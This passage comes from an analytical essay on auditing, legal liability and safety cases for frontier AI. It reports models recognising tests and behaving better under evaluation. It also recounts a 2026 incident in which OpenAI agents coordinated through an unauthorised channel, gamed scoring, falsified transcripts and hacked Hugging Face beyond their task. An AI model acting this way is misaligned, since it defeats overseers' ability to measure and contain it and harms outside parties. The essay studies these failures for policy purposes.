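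As safeguards, the scheme barred factories from using the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and auditors who reported falsely could lose their licence. But factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose half at random and changed four things for them:

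- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat readings.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agency also repeated some of their auditors' readings so that the researchers could compare the two groups. Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would look unremarkable. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

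Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than in the other group. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. It also covered only one scheme in one Indian state, so the same reforms might not work elsewhere.

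Still, it is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own examiner with little supervision. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have the largest AI developers hire their own licensed verifiers. Licensing may not be enough of a safeguard, since Gujarat licensed its auditors too. A government could instead assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

Repeat checks would be harder to apply fully to AI. The agency in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within a few weeks and repeat the reading. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of a developer's safety tests, but could not check an estimate of how likely a very rare catastrophe is this way.

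### Choosing the best result

AI developers run many of their own tests and decide which results to publish, so an unsafe model can pass by luck. Suppose a standard allows a safeguard to fail on at most 1 percent of dangerous requests, and the test uses 500 requests. A model with a true failure rate of 2 percent has about a 6.5 percent chance of passing, which requires five or fewer failures. If the developer tests ten equally unsafe versions and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 49 percent, even if every test is run honestly.

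Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The ranking measures popularity, not safety, but a company could choose which safety results to publish in the same way.

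A developer can also tune a model to a known test. If the 500 dangerous requests are public, the developer can train the model to refuse them and close variants. The score would improve even if the model still answered the same requests in another language. This can happen unintentionally, because published tests end up on web pages that developers use as training data, and engineers work on whatever weakness the latest test revealed.

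### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a document that a lawyer samples, a language model can sometimes detect a test and may act differently as a result.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it compared a random test with a random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats.

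In about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said without being asked that it suspected it was being tested, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report on the model. That figure leaves out any suspicion the model did not put into words. Both measurements are more than a year old, and today's much more capable models are probably better at recognising tests.

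A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside a model that were associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so at least part of the model's good behaviour may have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials would normally rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the model recognises 80 percent of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 600 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and they can rule out only a failure rate of one in 200. The developer would need 15,000 trials to reach the original target. If the model recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. In practice, the developer will not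 know what share the model recognises, so it cannot reliably correct for this.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, and investigators could hold them responsible for it. A language model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training without anyone at the company intending it. The developer may then run every test properly, publish every result and sign a false certificate in good faith. Changing how auditors are paid would not help, because nobody has misreported anything. A capable agent may even investigate the test itself. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly doing this when they broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

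### Which remedies work against which tricks

Most remedies work against some kinds of gaming and do little about others:

| Remedy | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for each topic or type of use | Good averages that hide a bad result | Rare topics, dishonest labels |
| Assigned auditors, central pay and repeat checks | False readings | Accurate readings from an unrealistic test |
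| Listing all tests in advance and publishing every result | Selective reporting | Tuning to a known test |
| New, secret test questions | Tuning | Models that recognise any test |
| Measurement in real use | Tuning and test recognition | Very rare disasters |
| Checking whether a procedure changes decisions | Cosmetic compliance | Sincere procedures that overlook a danger |
| Penalties for deception | Deliberate fraud | Accidents and legal gamesmanship |

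Some of these remedies conflict. Outsiders can criticise a published test, but developers can also train on it. A secret test prevents this, but the public must trust whoever writes it. An independent evaluator could keep the questions secret until after the test, then publish them and write new ones for the next model. This costs more, and it works only if the developer cannot see the questions while running the test.

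To detect cosmetic compliance, an auditor could ask how often a developer's safety committee has delayed a release, what evidence it had, and whether anyone overruled it. A committee that has never delayed a release may have seen only safe models, so the auditor would also need to look at the test results. For an outcome standard, the auditor should ask how many versions the developer tested and who labelled the answers, since the score alone doesn't show either.

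The best way to test a product that can detect tests is to measure it in real use, as was the case with Volkswagen's cars. For a language model, an evaluator could study a random sample of real conversations, with protection for users' privacy, or replay real requests that contain no sign of a test. Replaying is harder with an agent that books travel or changes files, because the evaluator has to simulate everything the agent would normally act on, and any flaw in the simulation could reveal the test. Observing the agent during real work avoids this problem, but its mistakes then have real consequences.

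## Would a reasonable process excuse an AI developer whose system caused harm?

Under ordinary American accident law, a developer that took reasonable care would usually owe nothing to the people its system injured. To win a case, a victim must show an injury and normally must also prove that the developer was careless. The main exception is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

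### Negligence

In law, negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. If a developer skipped a safety test that any sensible company would have run, but the test would have missed the danger anyway, then skipping it did not cause the injury and the victim's claim fails.

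A negligence claim therefore needs both a bad process and a bad outcome:

| | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | Not liable | Liable only where strict liability applies |
| **Careless developer** | Liable only if it broke a process rule, such as one in SB 53 | Liable for negligence |

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P should be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident.

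Suppose a developer wants to test how well its agents can hack. Stronger isolation would cost $2 million and cut the chance that the agents break into an outside company from 5 percent to 1 percent. If a break-in would cost that company $100 million, the isolation reduces the expected loss by 4 percent of $100 million, or $4 million, and leaving it out is negligent. If a break-in would cost only $30 million, the isolation reduces the expected loss by $1.2 million. The developer can leave it out without being negligent, and the outside company bears the loss if a break-in happens.

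Juries rarely calculate this explicitly. They decide what a reasonable company would have done, and the formula roughly describes what they should weigh. The formula works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If it lowers the yearly probability by one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million a year and leaving it out is plainly negligent. If it lowers the probability by one in ten million, it is worth only $100,000 a year. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so a developer and a victim could both apply the formula in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about negligence.

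A victim who can't find out what happened inside the company may still get the case to a jury. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), jurors may infer negligence from a kind of accident that seldom happens without it. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man walking past. The judge in *Qualcomm* reasoned similarly when she inferred concealment from missing documents. But the inference depends on experience of how such accidents usually happen, and courts have very little experience of AI agents escaping from a test.

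### Industry custom and official approval

A developer may argue that it did what every other AI company does. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast, and working radio receivers would have let their crews hear the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court justified its ruling by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

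Industry custom still counts as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that took fewer precautions than its rivals will struggle to explain why. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry legal weight in the same way, because a court can use them to decide what care was reasonable. This argument is more convincing for specific recommendations, because a jury can more easily tell whether a company monitored its tests than whether it "managed risk".

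Obeying the law is usually not a full defence either. Courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof, since the regulation may set only a minimum. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case. Breaking a safety law, however, often amounts to negligence if the law aimed to prevent that kind of accident.

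Congress can give official approval more legal weight, as it did with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had fully approved. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared mainly because it resembled an older one. At the time, the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a clearance. The manufacturer was protected only when officials had examined the safety of the device itself. No official examines an AI system in this way when its developer publishes a framework under SB 53.

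Courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own policy, but they don't treat the breach as proof of negligence. If they did, the company with the most ambitious policy would face the most liability, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less.

### Strict liability

Strict liability is the closest thing in accident law to an outcome standard. It traditionally applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Chatbots would probably fail this test because they are in common use, but experimental hacking agents might meet the common-use condition because few organisations run them. A hack that causes only financial loss might not count as physical harm, and victims can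 find it hard to recover such losses in negligence too.

Manufacturers are also strictly liable for some defective products, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. But when the complaint is about the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

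If courts judge care accurately and the company can pay for all the damage, negligence and strict liability give it the same reason to take precautions. In the hacking test example, a strictly liable developer would pay $2 million for the isolation because it is worth $4 million to the developer. But strict liability also affects whether the developer runs the test at all. Even with the isolation, a 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss remains, which is an expected cost of $1 million. A developer that values the test at $2.5 million will therefore run it under negligence, where it pays only the $2 million for isolation, but not under strict liability, where its total expected cost is $3 million.

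This is a good argument for strict liability when a large risk remains even if the developer is careful. Strict liability is also fairer to victims, who get compensation without having to prove what went wrong inside a company whose workings they cannot see.

### Damage beyond what a company can pay

Either rule works badly if the harm is greater than the company's assets, because a company cannot lose more than it has and so has little financial reason to prevent the part of the damage it could not pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

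Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to the public, since it would prevent a $1 trillion loss with a probability of one in 2,000. A strictly liable developer would save only one two-thousandth of $50 billion, or $25 million a year in expected liability, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on the safeguard.

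Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive in this example. A developer that adopts the safeguard owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, whereas one that leaves it out faces a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion. Adopting it therefore saves $50 million on average, which is still only a tenth of what the safeguard is worth. When a company can't cover the damage, a process standard can deter more than an outcome standard, provided that courts reliably notice the missing safeguard.

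Compulsory insurance would help because insurers could charge more for riskier models, but they may not be able to cover the worst cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

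The US nuclear industry has had this problem since the 1950s. Kierans and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest using similar caps to encourage AI developers to seek federal certification. The caps would make certification valuable to developers, but would weaken deterrence further. A $10 billion cap would reduce the $50 million incentive in the example to $10 million, so the public would depend almost entirely on the certifier to require the safeguard.

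### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of an AI developer's system harming an outsider during a test. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

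OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some had been given impossible exercises by mistake. Agents found they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 used it as an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. Their recorded reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, but hundreds of agents still worked on ways to deceive it, including altering the transcripts. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied, and all of them appear to have been small trials.

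The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents searched there for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. They found login credentials exposed on the internet, and by 11 July they could run their own programs on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, many after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Under either explanation, the attack was a by-product of trying to score well, which a developer can plan for more easily than an unexplained malfunction.

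These findings do not establish that OpenAI was negligent. METR agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced its drafting decisions.

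Two details in the report could still matter to a court. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared software system on 26 June. If the company knew this before the July test, the attack was much easier to foresee. If it learned of this only afterwards, the important question is whether reasonable monitoring would have caught this activity in time.

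### Two complaints

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 rely partly on this incident. Both bring claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and both allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. Neither is an ordinary negligence claim for compensation.

| | California | Four advocacy groups |
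|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November | 12 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies |
| Central allegation | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No reliable way to control these systems exists |
| Remedy sought | Changed practices, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | A halt to developing the most advanced models |

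The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reads much like a negligence case. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's summary.

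OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI adds that it notified the affected organisations, in a fuller version of the statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

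The first part of this reply appeals to industry custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows why that may not be enough. If every laboratory tests hacking agents in leaky environments, they may all be careless. The later improvements may persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but they don't show that the original precautions were reasonable.

In its allegation about missing safeguards, California objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments. Evaluators have a good reason to do this, because they cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But removing that protection makes it more important to isolate the test, and the state's best argument is about the isolation and monitoring. Both are familiar precautions, and a court could judge them without deciding whether anyone knows how to make a frontier model reliably obedient.

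The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. That claim does not depend on negligence, because under the Unfair Competition Law a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. A developer that tells the public its tests are contained promises a result, whereas a lawyer who signs a discovery response promises only a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. The developer could therefore be liable for breaking its promise even if it was careful.

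The penalties are modest unless the court counts many violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation, which could make the total far higher. Surrendering profits could also cost the defendants more than the penalties.

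The advocacy groups have a more radical theory. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that the companies do not fully understand their own systems and know of no reliable way to stop those systems from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The other two are developing self-improving AI and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, both of which the groups regard as unlawful in themselves.

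This argument resembles the case for strict liability, since the groups describe an activity that stays dangerous however carefully the companies carry it out. Always following sensible procedures would be a good answer to most of California's allegations about OpenAI's conduct. But to answer the groups, the companies would have to show that their methods of control work well enough, which is a claim about outcomes.

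Much of the groups' evidence consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. His estimate is better evidence of foreseeability than of the risk from any one model. A company can hardly call a disaster unforeseeable when its chief executive has publicly warned of one, but the estimate is a guess about the future of the whole technology.

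The groups must also show that the companies harmed them. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court has accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in some cases, but the groups would still have to connect their loss to particular unlawful practices. The Attorney General does not have to prove such a loss.

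Meta declined to comment on the groups' lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response by any defendant as of 13 November. California has not yet proved its allegations either.

The two theories partly conflict. If no reliable method of control exists, OpenAI could argue that it wasn't careless in failing to use one. California would answer that OpenAI could have used a better-isolated environment, watched the test more closely, or postponed it.

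### Does the tolerance for imperfect searches carry over?

Courts could reasonably excuse imperfect document searches because several conditions usually held: the stakes were limited, the methods had known error rates, an opponent could object, a court could correct mistakes, and the expense of a better search was out of proportion to its benefit. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions for everyday failures but hardly any for a catastrophe.

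The known damage from the July attack was modest. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. California alleges that OpenAI's agents have also gained unauthorised access to other targets, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. These intrusions are serious, but a court could treat them much like other data breaches. It could not treat a biological attack that way, so a good argument for leniency after an intrusion should not decide a case about a biological attack.

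A lawyer can cite studies of how much a review method misses and check them against a sample of her own archive. The 80 losses of control can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many comparable tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 8,000, it lost control in 1 percent of them, and if it ran eight million, in one in 100,000. Counting agents instead of incidents would not solve this, because the 700 attackers were working together and their failures were not independent.

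Counting failures is also harder here than in document review, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records that an investigator would use. METR found 96 transcripts with clear signs of this and expected that it had missed others. To read so much material, it also had to rely heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. For failures of this type, nobody has an error rate comparable to those for document review.

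In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs were able to object to the search process and could suggest keywords before the search began. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents and had no reason to know about the test. Outsiders have also had trouble getting information afterwards. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although the company says it has engaged constructively with the state.

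METR's investigators were much better placed than most outsiders, but their access depended on the developer's permission. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and examine whether a developer's planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months. This condition will remain mostly unmet until outsiders have a right to such an investigation. A lawsuit can help, since OpenAI's lawyers may have to search the company's files for California, but only after the harm has occurred.

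Some of the damage from July was reversible. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access by 13 July, and OpenAI says it has since introduced more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI also paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict it, and said it would not resume until those models had additional safeguards. But nobody can undo the agents' access to the five datasets, just as Creative Pipe could not undo its disclosure.

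How quickly the developer notices also matters. If OpenAI did learn of the attack only from its victim, then its process neither prevented the error nor detected it. A court should be less forgiving of a process that relies on others to find its mistakes. No later remedy would help people killed by a weapon built with a model's help.

**Costs in proportion to benefits.** This condition holds best for ordinary precautions. A developer can estimate what it costs to isolate a test and watch it around the clock, and July's events give some idea of the harm a failure causes. Hand's formula works reasonably well here and may well count against a developer that economised on monitoring. For catastrophic risks, the benefit of a precaution is harder to estimate because it is a tiny, unknown probability multiplied by an enormous loss.

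AI development also differs from a lawsuit in who is affected. In a lawsuit, both parties have a stake in the search, and a judge can make the party that wants more searching pay for it, as in *Biomet*. An AI developer and its customers get most of the benefit of releasing a model quickly, while strangers bear much of the risk. It would make no sense to ask a stranger such as Hugging Face to pay for better isolation at OpenAI.

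### Reasonable care can be very demanding

The best defense of a process standard is that it can demand the extra care these differences call for. Judges tolerated missed documents in *Biomet* because finding them would have cost more than they were probably worth. The same reasoning leads to a much stricter result when thousands of lives could be lost, because under Hand's formula a developer must take more burdensome precautions as the possible loss grows. Reasonable care may even require the developer to cancel a test or withhold a model, so a process standard does not have to excuse everyone who completes the paperwork.

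A process rule can also apply before anyone is hurt. A regulator can inspect the isolation of a test environment today, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay only after the agents have escaped, and it may not pay in full. Shavell's analysis also supports this reply, because the prospect of owing nothing if its process was reasonable can motivate a company that could never pay for all the damage.

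The reply is convincing for dangers already identified. It is weaker for a danger that a careful developer failed to imagine, since a court cannot fault the developer for omitting a precaution that nobody knew was necessary. The victims would then bear the whole loss from an experiment they did not choose and may not have known about. This problem was less serious when courts excused careful lawyers from sanctions, because the other side usually lost only some documents. For AI, a legislature could separate blame from compensation, so that a careful developer escapes penalties but still pays the people its system injured, as far as it and its insurers can afford.

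## What should a safety case show about process and results?

A developer uses a safety case to persuade a board, a regulator or a customer before a system goes into use, whereas a court judges the developer's care after an accident. The developer therefore has to argue for a result that nobody has seen yet. Its process matters mainly as a reason to trust the measurements behind that argument.

### The parts of the argument

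*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues explain that companies in other industries had usually shown safety by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave engineers little reason to examine the safety of a whole system.

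A safety case begins with a top claim, which states what counts as safe enough and in what setting. Sub-claims break it into smaller statements that would together make it true. Evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, supports the lowest sub-claims. Assumptions are conditions that must hold for the argument to work. Buhl and colleagues add that the reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

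In their sketch for a widely available AI model, the top claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sub-claims list dangerous abilities, and test results show that the model lacks each of them. The developer assumes that better tools and prompts, or a limited amount of further training, will improve the model by no more than a certain margin. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

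A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, because 50 novices who used it did no better than 50 who did not. A critic could attack the claim by producing a conversation in which the model gave real help. She could attack the evidence by showing that the novices had used an older version. Or she could accept the evidence and attack the inference by pointing out that the novices had one afternoon, while a determined attacker might have a year.

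Inferences are the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for resting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

### When a good method is evidence of a good result

The cook in Grossman and Cormack's comparison could trust the recipe for roast turkey only because earlier turkeys had turned out well.

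Evidence about how a developer built and checked an AI model includes training records, decisions about which data to remove, and the minutes of safety reviews. Evidence about the model's behaviour includes test scores, usage logs and incidents. A training record supports a claim about behaviour only if that kind of training is known to work on similar models in similar situations.

Researchers have started to collect such results. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method intended to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. The method cut the rate from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This links a method to a measured result, but only for the tests and models in that study. Somebody also has to reduce the remaining risk or decide to accept it.

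Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines evidence about process and behaviour. One of its eight main claims on this subject concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company has not discovered. Four sub-claims support this:

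- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training process actually used produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

None of the four establishes more than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion has to come from combining them. That works well only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

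Suppose a developer estimates, from what it knows about its training process, a 20 percent chance of a hidden fault. Its tests would reveal such a fault 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5 percent. But suppose any training that produces the fault also tends to teach the model to pass the tests, so that the tests would reveal the fault only 20 percent of the time. Then, if the tests find nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.16 ÷ 0.96, or about 17 percent.

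Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. A safety case should therefore report the scores and explain how the tests differ from the training.

### What the proposals for frontier AI ask for

Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case, which is an argument about one system, from a company's safety framework, which is a general plan. A developer that has followed its framework must still show why following it makes the risk acceptable, including why it set each capability threshold where it did. By this standard, compliance with SB 53 would be one piece of evidence in a safety case but could not replace the case.

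Feakins and colleagues think that most proposals of this kind start too late in a system's life. In these proposals, the developer builds a model, finds no serious problems before release, and argues from this that the model is safe. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. They want AI developers to record the hazards they identify before training, what they do about each one and what risk remains, and to keep the safety case current until they retire the system.

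In their example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two dangers: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards.

Tests at release are not enough, especially when a model may recognise that it is being tested. But AI developers lack aviation's long record of results, so a developer could document every decision about its training data and still not know whether those decisions made the model safer.

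Cotra objects to the emphasis on checking safety cases, at least for now. She helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in but gives these views as her own. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence and see which evaluators do good work.

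Her argument is strong against asking an auditor to confirm a vague statement such as "our safeguards are robust", but weaker against a safety case with a precise top claim, because the developer has to say what evidence would prove that claim wrong. An investigator also needs some claim to test, and a list of defeaters is a reasonable place to start.

The proposals also differ on timing. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found regularly assessing a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its release. A case written for release can miss risks from a model that staff already use inside the company. Anthropic's August report covers such a model, labeled "Model 2".

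A year earlier, the company had published a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the company's summer 2025 models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The company published it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen complete drafts and other unpublished material, and both organisations revised their documents during the review. This process was closer to the negotiated searches in *Da Silva Moore* than to an assessment of a finished document.

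### How a safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a cramped bay near the wing, and that the basic flaw was decades old.

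BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the results. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

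In the safety case, analysts rated a leak from the fuel system as improbable, meaning it might happen to one aircraft during the life of the fleet. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry counted an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The analysts could have found this mistake by comparing their assumption with the maintenance records.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. He also listed common faults in other military safety cases, including excessive length and audits that checked only the process. The Nimrod safety case had a hazard list, an independent adviser and a signature, so an audit that checked only for these would have missed the danger.

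AI developers could repeat most of these mistakes. They may assume a model is safe because it has served millions of users without a disaster, and its safety team may then look for arguments to justify a release the company has already planned.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued that using safety cases in certification invites confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to explain away evidence that it is not. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could become unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

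Buhl and colleagues count Leveson among the critics who think safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, because the companies that produced the Nimrod case presumably also believed they had done good work.

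John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University offered a better reply. They proposed that engineers build the argument around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Confidence in the claim should grow as the engineers identify and eliminate them. A safety team that uses this method has to look for problems as it writes its case.

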